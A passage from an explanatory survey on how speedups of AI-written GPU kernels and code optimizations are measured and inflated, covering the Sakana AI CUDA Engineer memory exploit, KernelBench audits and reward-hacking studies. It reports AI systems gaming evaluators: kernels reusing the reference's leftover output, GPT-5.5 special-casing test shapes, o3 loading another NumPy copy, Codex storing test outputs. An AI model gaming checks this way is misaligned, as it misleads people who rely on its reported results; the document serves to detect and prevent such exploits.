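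Inlining for speed was harder. In *Magellan*, slides for an October 2025 developers' meeting, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) explain that data-center performance is difficult to model as a reward for a neural network. The Magellan system avoids this by rebuilding the compiler with each candidate rule and timing a large program, in this case the C++ compiler clang. A search with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at a rule that made clang 2.4% slower than LLVM's hand-written rule did. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro, also starting from scratch, had at best matched LLVM's rule after 100 rounds, or about a week. It produced a 0.61% improvement only when it started from the earlier search's best rule.

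The same system had needed a day and a half to reduce size by 5.23%. Noise and slow evaluation probably explain only part of the difference. There may also have been less to gain, because LLVM's developers have spent decades tuning its inlining for speed, and the baseline in this experiment already used a profile of which code runs most often. Part of a gain as small as 0.61% could also be luck in the timing measurements, since Magellan tried 40 parameter settings in each round and kept the best.

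Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) also use measured time in *AutoPass*, but try very few candidates. They have language-model agents read LLVM's reports on what it could not optimize, edit the -O3 sequence, time the result and try again. They argue that most earlier language-model work on compilers concentrated on static goals such as code size because the outcomes are directly observable. AutoPass achieved average speedups over -O3 of 1.043x on an Intel processor and 1.117x on the ARM processor of a Raspberry Pi.

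### Sound timing practice

AutoPass runs each candidate three times and accepts it if its average time is lower than the best so far. This rule is subject to the optimizer's curse. Suppose an optimizer tries three candidates, all as fast as the baseline, and the standard deviation of a single run is 1%. Each three-run average then has a standard deviation of 0.58%, and the lowest of the four averages, including the baseline's, will be about 0.6% below the true time. This error is small compared with AutoPass's gains. If single runs varied by 12%, as in the study of code efficiency, the false gain would be about 7%.

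Timing the winner again removes this bias if the new runs aren't used to choose it. In CompilerGym's experiments, Cummins and colleagues used the median of three runs during the search and the median of 30 for the final result. Four of the five search methods beat -O3, with speedups of 1.053 to 1.093. The fifth, an established tool called OpenTuner, had a final speedup of 0.822, so its programs ran slower than the baseline even after an hour of search per program. The study does not establish whether noise misled the search, but the longer measurement prevented a slowdown from being reported as a speedup.

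A confidence interval shows whether a measured difference is larger than the noise. If each version runs *n* times and single runs have a relative standard deviation *s*, the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages is roughly

± 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

To measure a difference to within one percentage point, an engineer needs about 8 runs of each version when *s* is 1% and about 1,100 when *s* is 12%. Reducing the noise first therefore usually takes less effort than adding runs. Engineers can reserve a machine for the test, fix the processor's clock speed and alternate between the two versions so that gradual changes in temperature affect both. Timing GPU code raises further problems, covered under audits of reported speedups.

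More runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative input. On a very small input, a slow algorithm can finish as quickly as a fast one, so *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* uses inputs on which their running times differ. A compiler can also fit one input too closely. Li and colleagues warn of this in profile-guided optimization, where the compiler uses records of earlier runs to decide which code to optimize most. If those runs differ from real use, the program may become slower in production. An engineer should therefore tune on some inputs and report times on others, both for each program and on average.

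## The 2025 AI CUDA Engineer case

Even careful timing is misleading if the program skips part of the calculation. In February 2025, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs. The company claimed that these kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside users found that some of the fastest kernels had passed the correctness test without doing the full calculation.

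### The search and its headline results

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes a system that worked through KernelBench's 250 tasks. A language model first rewrites each PyTorch program as a plain function, then translates that into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or gives the wrong output, the model receives a summary of the error and tries again. An evolutionary search then looks for faster versions in ten rounds of four candidates. The system can also show the model kernels that worked on similar tasks.

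During the search, each new prompt includes up to five kernels whose output matched the PyTorch reference's, ordered from slowest to fastest so that the model can identify what made the later ones faster. A kernel that passes the correctness check without doing the computation would run very quickly, so the system would present it to the model as the best example so far.

The claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times described the best results. The paper reports a median speedup of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks, and 1.52 times over the 186 tasks where the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The largest speedups were on a few tasks, such as one that applies a 3D convolution, normalizes the result and averages it. For that task, the paper lists a speedup of 112 times for a kernel from the translation stage, before the prompts asked for speed.

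### A correct answer left in memory

An X user known as main_horse tested some of the released kernels and identified the fault. One kernel, advertised at 150 times the speed of PyTorch, was about 3 times slower when it did the whole calculation, so the advertised figure was too high by a factor of about 450.

The fault arose from the way PyTorch reuses GPU memory. When a program releases a block of memory, PyTorch keeps the block and reuses it for a later request of a suitable size without erasing it. Sakana's evaluator ran the reference first, which left a copy of the correct output in released memory. PyTorch could then assign the same block to the candidate kernel's output. If the kernel left all or part of the block unwritten, the evaluator read the reference's numbers there and accepted them as the kernel's.

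Running the candidate before the reference exposed the fault, because the correct answer was not yet in memory. Filling the output memory with a wrong value before each run also works, because any number that the kernel fails to write stays wrong. A stricter tolerance would not have caught the fault, because the two outputs match exactly. Extra random inputs would not have helped either if the reference computed each new answer just before the candidate ran.

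The size of such a false speedup depends mainly on how long the task's reference code takes to run. If an empty kernel takes 10 microseconds to start, the computed speedup is 150x for a reference that takes 1.5 milliseconds and 1,500x for one that takes 15 milliseconds.

This is an evaluator exploit, and it may have begun by accident. Language models often write faulty kernels, and more than 40% of the roughly 30,000 in Sakana's archive failed the test. A common programming mistake, such as starting too few threads to cover the whole output, would normally get a kernel rejected, but here it could produce one that passed and looked very fast.

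A fault that few candidates trigger can affect a much larger share of the winning kernels. The search tried 40 candidates on each of 250 tasks, or 10,000 in all. If one candidate in 1,000 triggered the fault at random, about ten would do so, mostly on different tasks, and each would probably become the fastest recorded kernel for its task. A fault triggered by 0.1% of candidates would then affect the winning kernel on about 4% of tasks. The true rate is unknown, and showing winning kernels to the model as examples could have raised it.

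METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had described a similar problem six days before Sakana's announcement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, removed a result that was "way too fast" because it believed the kernel had received the memory holding the reference's answer. Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana had also thrown out some early results because its system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Discarding the bad kernels was evidently not enough, since the evaluator could still accept new ones.

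### Sakana's statement

By February 24, Sakana had published a statement, which Halfacree quotes. The company conceded that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". It added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had closed many of these loopholes. It apologized to readers and promised to revise the paper and the results.

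Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarizes a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha gave a new estimate. Preliminary results suggested an improvement "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1x to 2x.

Lange and colleagues also added a passage to the February paper that credits main_horse and describes the exploit. They write that the exploit affected "a small percentage of cases", but neither the paper nor the statement gives a count.

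### Large speedups without the memory fault

Some implausible speedups remained after the memory fault was repaired. In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks they considered contaminated. They describe false speedups of 50 to 120 times and print two of the kernels responsible.

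One of these kernels multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies all the zeros too. For matrices with 1,000 rows, that takes 1,000 times as many multiplications as necessary. The kernel multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which made it 51 times faster than the reference.

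The other kernel exploits a task whose answer never changes. The reference performs a 3D convolution, averages the result down to one value at each position and applies softmax, which rescales a set of values to add up to 1. When the set has only one value, softmax always returns 1, so the convolution has no effect on the final output. The language model wrote this in a code comment and had the kernel output the constant directly, for a 124x speedup. The source still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them.

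Both methods give the correct output, and the timings may also be accurate, although Lange and colleagues call these kernels "cheating". The problem is that the reference does pointless work, which makes it a wrong baseline in the sense used earlier, so a 124x speedup on this task is no evidence that the system can write a fast convolution.

The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 comes from new runs with newer language models, so it does not measure how much of the February result was false. The filter also excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them because another language model judged the reference inefficient, and some of those tasks may have had real speedups. A few extreme values also have a large effect on an average. A single speedup of 124 adds 0.62 to a mean over 200 tasks.

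The September paper also introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark meant to prevent these problems. Its tasks come from training a small image classifier and from running larger image and language models. It tests each kernel with several sets of starting values and input sizes, and covers the calculations needed for both training and use. The best speedups outside the training calculations were about 2.5x.

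Some of those gains depended on the input size used during the search. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on sizes they had not been tuned for, but the kernel for part of a larger image model kept its advantage. The system also uses language models to check kernels for errors before testing them on a GPU. These checks were 73% to 82% accurate, depending on the type of error, so they can save GPU time but can't replace the test.

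### Re-measuring the released kernels

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEngineer*, provide more direct evidence about the February kernels. They measured Sakana's released kernels for KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks. They also rebuilt the AI CUDA Engineer from its published description, fixed the exploit and ran it on the same tasks. All figures below use ordinary PyTorch as the baseline.

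| Measurement | Sakana's reported results | Released kernels, measured again | Repaired replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup, all tasks | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Median speedup, successful tasks | 1.52 | 1.66 | 2.94 |
| Successful tasks | 63 | 22 | 49 |

A median of 0.82 means the typical released kernel was slower than PyTorch. However, the drop from 63 successful tasks to 22 probably has several causes. Guo and colleagues warn that the reported figures came from a private script and are not comparable with the other two columns. Sakana also counted a tie with PyTorch as a success, whereas Guo and colleagues required a speedup above 1. Many of these operations finish in microseconds, so small timing differences can turn a slight gain into a slight loss.

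The choice of baseline matters here too. The released kernels were faster than torch.compile on 60 tasks, compared with 69 in Sakana's paper. Most of the claimed successes held up against that baseline, but the median speedup fell from 2.53 to 1.38.

The replication is better evidence of what the method can do. Its median speedup of 1.10 is at the bottom of Ha's revised range, and its kernels were faster than PyTorch on about half of the tasks, so the search evidently finds some faster kernels. But the replication did not filter the tasks as Sakana later did, so some of its speedups may be over inefficient reference code, such as the reference for diagonal matrices. It also left out one part of the original search because the February paper did not describe it in enough detail to reproduce.

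### A correction and a replacement

Sakana admitted the error and apologized, but it did not retract the February paper. The online version includes the added passage about the exploit but still reports the original median speedups and success counts. Its abstract also still reports speedups of at least 50x on diagonal matrix multiplication and 3D convolutions, which are the kinds of tasks that Lange and colleagues excluded in September.

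The promised revision was a new paper with new experiments. Sakana AI has replaced the original announcement on its website with the new paper's abstract. The archive of kernels remained available after the correction, and Sakana AI's pages for individual kernels were still online months later. Lange and colleagues had offered the archive as training data for other language models, and a model trained on kernels wrongly labeled as correct could learn to repeat their mistakes.

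### From one case to a rate

The case shows that an optimizer can produce large false speedups through a simple fault in its evaluator, even when the evaluator checks every candidate for correctness. Outsiders were able to establish the mechanism by running the released kernels and reversing the order of the test. The fault also occurs outside Sakana's system. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists empty kernels that reuse the reference's memory among the common exploits the lab's researchers have seen.

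These cases do not show how common such faults are. Sakana, METR and the Stanford lab all worked with KernelBench or evaluators based on it, so their experiences are not independent samples of engineering practice. Public cases are also likely to involve unusually large errors, because a claimed 150x speedup attracts attention, while a false 1.3x speedup looks plausible and may never be checked. Sakana's error was easier to find because the company released its kernels. A company that kept its kernels private could have the same fault without outsiders noticing.

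## Audits of reported speedups: baselines, test inputs, tolerances and timing

Audits give a better idea of how common inflated speedups are. Most audits of AI-written GPU kernels use KernelBench, whose 250 tasks are 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3). Auditors have found speedups inflated by slow baselines, narrow test inputs, tolerances larger than the correct answer, and timers that miss some of the work or mostly measure something else.

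### The baseline: PyTorch with its fast mode off

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in May 2026. Each model wrote five separate kernels per task with no feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted. Under the usual KernelBench procedure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest average speedup, 1.43. With a faster baseline and some hidden test inputs, its average fell to 0.88, meaning its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch.

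Recent Nvidia GPUs contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices quickly. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, PyTorch makes full use of them only if the programmer turns on a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs to about three significant digits. KernelBench leaves this mode off. Suppose TF32 makes a large multiplication three times as fast. A kernel that turns on TF32 and then calls Nvidia's standard library would show a speedup of 3 against a baseline with TF32 off and 1 against a baseline with it on. A PyTorch user could get the same speed by adding one line of code to turn on TF32.

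The baseline mattered most at Level 2, where many tasks include a matrix multiplication. Switching the baseline to TF32 cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85. At Level 1, the hidden inputs cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90. The next table counts a task under the baseline if TF32 at least halved at least one model's speedup, and under hidden inputs if they exposed an error in at least one model's kernel.

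| Level | Baseline only | Hidden inputs only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single operations | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| 2, chains of operations | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 3, complete networks | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

The new baseline may unfairly penalize some kernels. In one Level 2 task, a matrix multiplication comes before several faster operations, which GPT-5.5 merged into a single kernel. Its solution scored 0.21, making it about five times slower than the baseline. The researchers estimate that the multiplication takes about 0.8 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds, so merging the remaining steps badly is unlikely to explain the slowdown. More likely, the kernel called Nvidia's library with TF32 off while the baseline had it on. The researchers replaced the baseline's time without asking the models for new kernels, and they acknowledge that this penalizes kernels that rely on the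 library.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90 at Level 1, 1.63 at Level 2 and 1.12 at Level 3, although it solved fewer tasks correctly. Its solution to the task above scored 1.70. So the 0.88 figure probably understates what the model can do when both sides use the same mode, and 1.43 overstates the gain for anyone who already uses TF32.

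### The inputs: test data with no negative numbers

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench tested it only on random numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5's solution checks whether the input has the test's exact dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returns it untouched. This produced a speedup of 374, the highest in the study. For any other dimensions the program runs a proper ReLU kernel, so a test with different sizes would have missed the shortcut. The researchers instead kept the sizes and multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the negative inputs exposed the shortcut.

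The hidden inputs also catch ordinary bugs. Another GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, a method that loses accuracy as the inputs grow. It passed the standard test but was off by as much as 0.236 on the tripled inputs. Therefore, not all of the 35 tasks that the hidden inputs affected are cases of reward hacking.

Some faulty kernels passed on every version of the inputs. In one task, the program averages the errors between about a billion predictions and their targets. A kernel by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 paired the predictions with the wrong targets. Because the predictions and targets were both random, the average barely changed, and the kernel scored 8.3.

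To look for more such cases, Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the source code of the 453 kernels that still beat the baseline. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and the researchers judged four of them, or 0.9% of the total, to be hacks. The share of incorrect kernels is probably higher, because one model alone flagged eight more, which the researchers describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Counting those eight brings the share to 2.6%. The other model alone flagged 34, mostly over unusual inputs such as invalid numbers.

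### The tolerance: a correct answer smaller than the permitted error

One KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, and the largest is about 0.000004. KernelBench permits an error of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones, so an output of all zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* checked the first 60 Level 1 tasks and found that all-zero outputs pass two of them at the 32-bit tolerance and four at the 16-bit tolerance.

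Two kernels in that study's own 16-bit results passed the softmax task because of this fault. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Each row has 384 such blocks, so its outputs added up to 384 instead of 1. Individual outputs were only about 0.001, well within the tolerance. The kernel scored 1.741, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The second kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283. The researchers investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

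Measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output fixes this problem. An all-zero answer then has an error of 100%, however small the correct values are. For softmax, the evaluator can also check that each row adds up to 1, which would have caught both kernels. A lower fixed tolerance of 0.0001 would have caught the first kernel but would still accept zeros.

### The timer: tasks that finish in microseconds

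In the first version of KernelBench, dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks took only microseconds on an Nvidia H100. Starting a kernel also takes several microseconds, so the measured times were mostly startup. If each start takes 5 microseconds and PyTorch runs four operations with 1 microsecond of work each, the total is 24 microseconds. A kernel that merges the four operations starts only once and takes 9 microseconds, a speedup of 2.7 times. With 500 times as much data, merging would reduce the time from 2,020 microseconds to 2,005, a speedup of less than 1%, unless it also saved some of the work. The larger speedup is real for tiny inputs but is weak evidence of the speedup on the larger inputs that matter in practice.

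Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab fixed this in KernelBench v0.1 by resizing the tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. But resizing can make the tolerance problem worse, because longer softmax rows have smaller outputs.

A timer can also stop too early. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. If a kernel puts 2 milliseconds of work on a second stream and the timer measures only the first, it might record 0.02 milliseconds, which makes the kernel look 100 times faster than it is. The Stanford lab lists this among the common exploits. METR discarded 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them reliably.

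METR had already removed 45 of the 250 tasks by its own count, or 43 by Stanford's. Some had outputs between −0.01 and 0.01, within the tolerance at the time. Others had outputs that barely changed when the random inputs changed, so a kernel could store one answer and return it every time. Stanford kept some of the tasks METR had flagged, because real programs also contain redundant operations, and repaired most of the rest.

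In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found three Level 2 tasks whose correct answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Testing on hidden inputs can't catch this because zero is correct for every input, so the researchers excluded the three tasks from their averages.

### Averages, repeated attempts and missing failures

Even accurate measurements can produce very different headline figures. Suppose a model writes kernels for five tasks that each take PyTorch the same amount of time. Four kernels are correct, with speedups of 4x, 1.2x, 0.8x and 0.5x, and the fifth fails.

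| Way of combining the results | Headline speedup |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the correct kernels | 1.63 |
| Geometric mean of the correct kernels | 1.18 |
| Geometric mean, using PyTorch wherever the kernel is slower or fails | 1.37 |
| Total time, using PyTorch only where the kernel fails | 0.94 |
| Total time, using PyTorch wherever the kernel is slower or fails | 1.22 |

The geometric mean of *n* speedups is the *n*th root of their product. It suits ratios because speedups of 2 and 0.5 average to 1. It is also less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to extremely high values. If 99 kernels exactly match PyTorch and one falsely scores 374, the arithmetic mean is 4.73 and the geometric mean is 1.06. A few extreme results can still shift it. Including the three tasks whose answer is always zero would have raised GPT-5.5's geometric mean at Level 2 from 0.85 to about 0.98.

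A stricter correctness test can raise the average speedup if the average leaves out failures. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the number of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose because the 16 tasks that dropped out had an average speedup of about 0.16 or less, not because any kernel became faster. Reports should therefore always give the number of failures alongside an average over correct kernels.

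Reporting the best of several attempts also raises the reported speedup. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of writing a kernel with a speedup of 2 and otherwise writes one with a speedup of 0.5. The geometric mean speedup is 0.66 for a single attempt and 1.27 for the best of five. The higher figure is legitimate if the user is also willing to run five attempts and the evaluator can identify the best kernel.

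These choices make results hard to compare across studies. In February 2025, METR reported an average speedup of 1.81 for OpenAI's o3-mini, a much older model than GPT-5.5. But METR's agent made 300 attempts per task and built on its earlier ones, and METR counted every failure or slowdown as a speedup of 1, so its average could not fall below 1. This rule makes sense for a user who can keep the PyTorch version whenever it is faster. Such a user would also benefit from GPT-5.5 at Level 2, despite its average of 0.85, because it beat the TF32 baseline on 65% of the tasks.

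### False gains in ordinary software

The same problems affect benchmarks in which an agent speeds up a whole software repository. In *GSO* (2025), the agent receives a real codebase that a human programmer once optimized, and it succeeds if its changes to the code pass the tests and achieve at least 95% of the human's speedup. The prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces, tells the agent not to tailor its changes to the inputs in the example script.

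Agents often did so anyway. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, had GPT-5 compare each patch with the human's and vote several times on whether it was a reward hack. On average, it classified 30% of attempts as hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of verdicts by hand while tuning the system but give no error rate. Most of these hacks were too slow to affect the main score, and at the 95% threshold the rate was between 1% and 5%.

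*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes several of these patches. OpenAI's o3 was asked to speed up NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and added a file that made Python load a different, already installed copy of NumPy. The evaluator therefore never timed the code o3 was supposed to improve. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed a quick way to tell whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, and checked only the first, middle and last entries. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that check, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. Unlike the o3 patch, which is an evaluator exploit, this is a shortcut that a hurried programmer might also take.

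Whether a speedup counts as real sometimes depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) describes agents that worked out how the test exercised a program and rewrote the program to suit that test. It notes that this specialization can be good engineering if the program will always run the same workload. It becomes a false gain when researchers present it as evidence of general optimization skill.

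Timing the same workload repeatedly creates another loophole. Suppose a calculation takes 10 seconds, and an agent makes the program save the answer and return it in 0.01 seconds on later calls. The average over ten runs is about 1 second, which looks like a tenfold speedup even though the first run is no faster. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 498 repository tasks, added checks against saving answers between runs after agents had tried it. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that those checks missed answers saved within a single process.

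The researchers measured the effect on 100 of the SWE-fficiency tasks. An agent that received only its running times as feedback matched the human's speedup on 62% of the tasks, but on only 44% after the researchers removed hacks. Of the 18 patches they removed, 14 saved results or kept other information between runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment and timed only the first run, the agent matched the human on 49% of the tasks, or 46% after they removed three hacks. Timing only the first run thus eliminated most of the false successes and barely changed the number of genuine ones.

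Human solutions can be unreliable targets too. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the human patches from three benchmarks three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human patch faster in all 12 runs | Patch met the benchmark's own standard in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
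| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

*SWE-Perf* (2025) did worst because its human patches save so little time. By the benchmark's own cautious measure, the median saving was 0.03%, while results for a typical task varied by 1.4 percentage points between runs, so an agent that matches the human on such a task may not have made the code any faster. One likely reason for the small savings is that SWE-Perf times the repositories' ordinary unit tests, which may hardly use the improved code.

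Chen and colleagues also found that one bad result can dominate a benchmark score. SWE-fficiency divides each agent's speedup by the human's and takes the harmonic mean, which weights very low values heavily. One task accounted for 33.6% of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score, and dropping it would raise the score from its official 0.225 to about 0.34. When the researchers limited the penalty for any one task, six of eight models changed rank.

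### Agents that test and revise their code

Unlike the models in KernelBench-Verified, most agents can run their code, read the errors and try again. Deng and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5.1 test results and a summary of where the program spent its time, and let it submit up to five patches. Excluding hacks, it matched the human on 39.2% of GSO tasks and 74% of SWE-fficiency tasks, compared with 19.6% and 26% for a standard agent using the same model. The extra attempts do not explain the whole gain. Running the standard agent five times and using the hidden test results to choose the best patch reached only 26.5% on GSO and 68% on SWE-fficiency, at more than twice the cost.

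Recent agents also beat kernels that experts have already optimized, which is much stronger evidence of skill than beating plain PyTorch. In a 2026 contest, the system in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) wrote a kernel for mixture-of-experts language models, which use only part of the network for each word. In the official evaluation, it ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models. *KernelArc* (2026), a multi-agent system, ranked first on four selected tasks in a snapshot of the public leaderboard for SOL-ExecBench, which compares kernels with optimized Nvidia baselines. According to *Omokage* (2026), the best models now replace whole algorithms in scientific programs instead of only tuning loops, though they rarely stop at the right time.

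A verified kernel speedup may save little time in a real program. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, 22 of GPT-5.6's kernels for 56 tasks were faster than the best of three PyTorch baselines, with a median speedup of 1.235. Such kernels could affect 9% to 17% of the measured running time in large language models, because most of that time goes to library kernels that experts have already tuned. In a recommendation system, the share was 58%. The study projects an overall saving of 1.3% to 2.5% for the language models and 8.6% for the recommendation system, assuming that AI can't improve the expert-tuned kernels. The contest result over FlashInfer suggests that it sometimes can, so the savings may be larger.

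## Experiments that give the optimizer more search

Audits count false gains in finished results, so they cannot show whether a longer search would have produced more. To find out, some researchers run one optimizer for longer and compare its score with its score on a held-out test. Others have used kernel speed as a reward for training language models.

### From 10 steps to 100

The most direct test is in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. For 100 steps, their agent edited a program, ran a public evaluation and used the score to choose which version of the program to edit next. The researchers then scored the result on a private evaluation. They tested five versions of the agent with three language models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude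 Opus 4.5.

On 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the speedup of the kernel alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used the kernel. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems on subjects such as scheduling and packing, the public evaluation used a limited number of test cases and the private one used the full set. A run counted as reward hacking if it improved on the starting program's public score but not its private score. By this measure, 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs were hacks.

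The paper's abstract reports that the percentage of reward hacking on KernelBench grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The body of the paper instead describes these figures as the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a private gain. The two definitions agree only if every task with a private gain also has a public one. The paper does not explain why the figure at 100 steps, when the runs ended, is lower than the overall 73.8%.

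The difference can increase even if the longer search improved the kernels. Suppose 40% of tasks have a public gain after 10 steps and 14% have a private one, and after 100 steps the shares are 86% and 28%. The difference grows from 26 to 58 points even though the share of tasks with a real gain has doubled. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly select exploits. That may be right, but a growing difference would also fit the benign case in the theory, where real quality keeps improving, but more slowly than the score.

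The share of tasks with a false gain grows more slowly than it would if every step had the same independent chance of producing one. Under that assumption, 26.4% after 10 steps would imply a 3% chance per step, and 95% of tasks would have a false gain after 100 steps. Perhaps many tasks offer few ways to produce one. The study stopped at 100 steps, so it does not show whether the share levels off soon afterward or approaches 100%.

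### Overfitting, noise and deliberate exploits

The study counts much more than cheating as reward hacking. One of its examples is a kernel that disables gradients, which a network needs for training. Such a kernel fails the private evaluation, but it could work well in a finished model that only answers queries. On ALE-Bench, a hack is a program that fits the public test cases too closely, and any optimizer can produce one.

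Measurement noise also adds to the count of hacks. Suppose a kernel accounts for 1% of training time and the agent makes it twice as fast, which speeds up training by 0.5%. If measurements of training speed have a standard deviation of 1%, there is a 31% chance that this real gain will not show up and the run will count as a hack. Noise can also push the public score of a useless change above 1.

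The 73.8% therefore estimates how often a public gain fails to carry over to a more realistic use, not how often agents exploit faults. *SpecBench*, a later benchmark from the same company, gives some idea of the difference. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features. The researchers examined the resulting programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked alone but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables.

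A rare exploit can still ruin a search. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table. Here, more search made the chosen program worse, as the theory predicts when a fault gives a useless candidate an extreme score.

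The average pattern on SpecBench was less clear. The typical gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew in several settings but stayed fairly flat with one search strategy, which refined a single program and kept the best version so far. The typical gap never disappeared during the search. The worst gaps also persisted throughout and often widened.

### Asking the agent to review its own search

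Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy called retrospection. The language model reviews the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and judges whether the agent is exploiting the benchmark. If it decides the agent is doing so, the program includes that judgment in later prompts. The evaluator and the scores stay the same. The next table gives the percentage of runs that counted as hacks, averaged over the three models.

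| When the model reviews the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, two of the settings cut the rate by 17 and 19 points. Each KernelBench figure covers 387 runs, so drops this large are unlikely to come from luck in individual runs. But there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not, and the paper gives none. Reviewing each new best score, the most successful setting on KernelBench, raised the rate on ALE-Bench by 21 points. The ALE-Bench figures cover only ten problems, so the smaller differences between them could easily be chance.

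A lower hacking rate is also not always an improvement. A more cautious agent may find fewer public gains, which lowers the rate without making any program faster. The paper does not report whether real gains became more common.

Changing what the search selects for may work better. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a program that rewrites the code of an optimizing agent. It keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions score higher on tests that the agent cannot see. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On 38 kernel tests not used for selection, the hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the last one.

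That is a drop from only 21 cases to 12, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also could not tell which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is that the program added a reminder to every coding prompt that private tests would determine the model's score. The result suggests that a longer search does not necessarily increase hacking if private scores determine which rewrites are kept.

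### Kernel speed as a training reward

A search exploits a fault in the evaluator on one task at a time, but training can spread the exploit to every task because each rewarded answer makes similar answers more likely.

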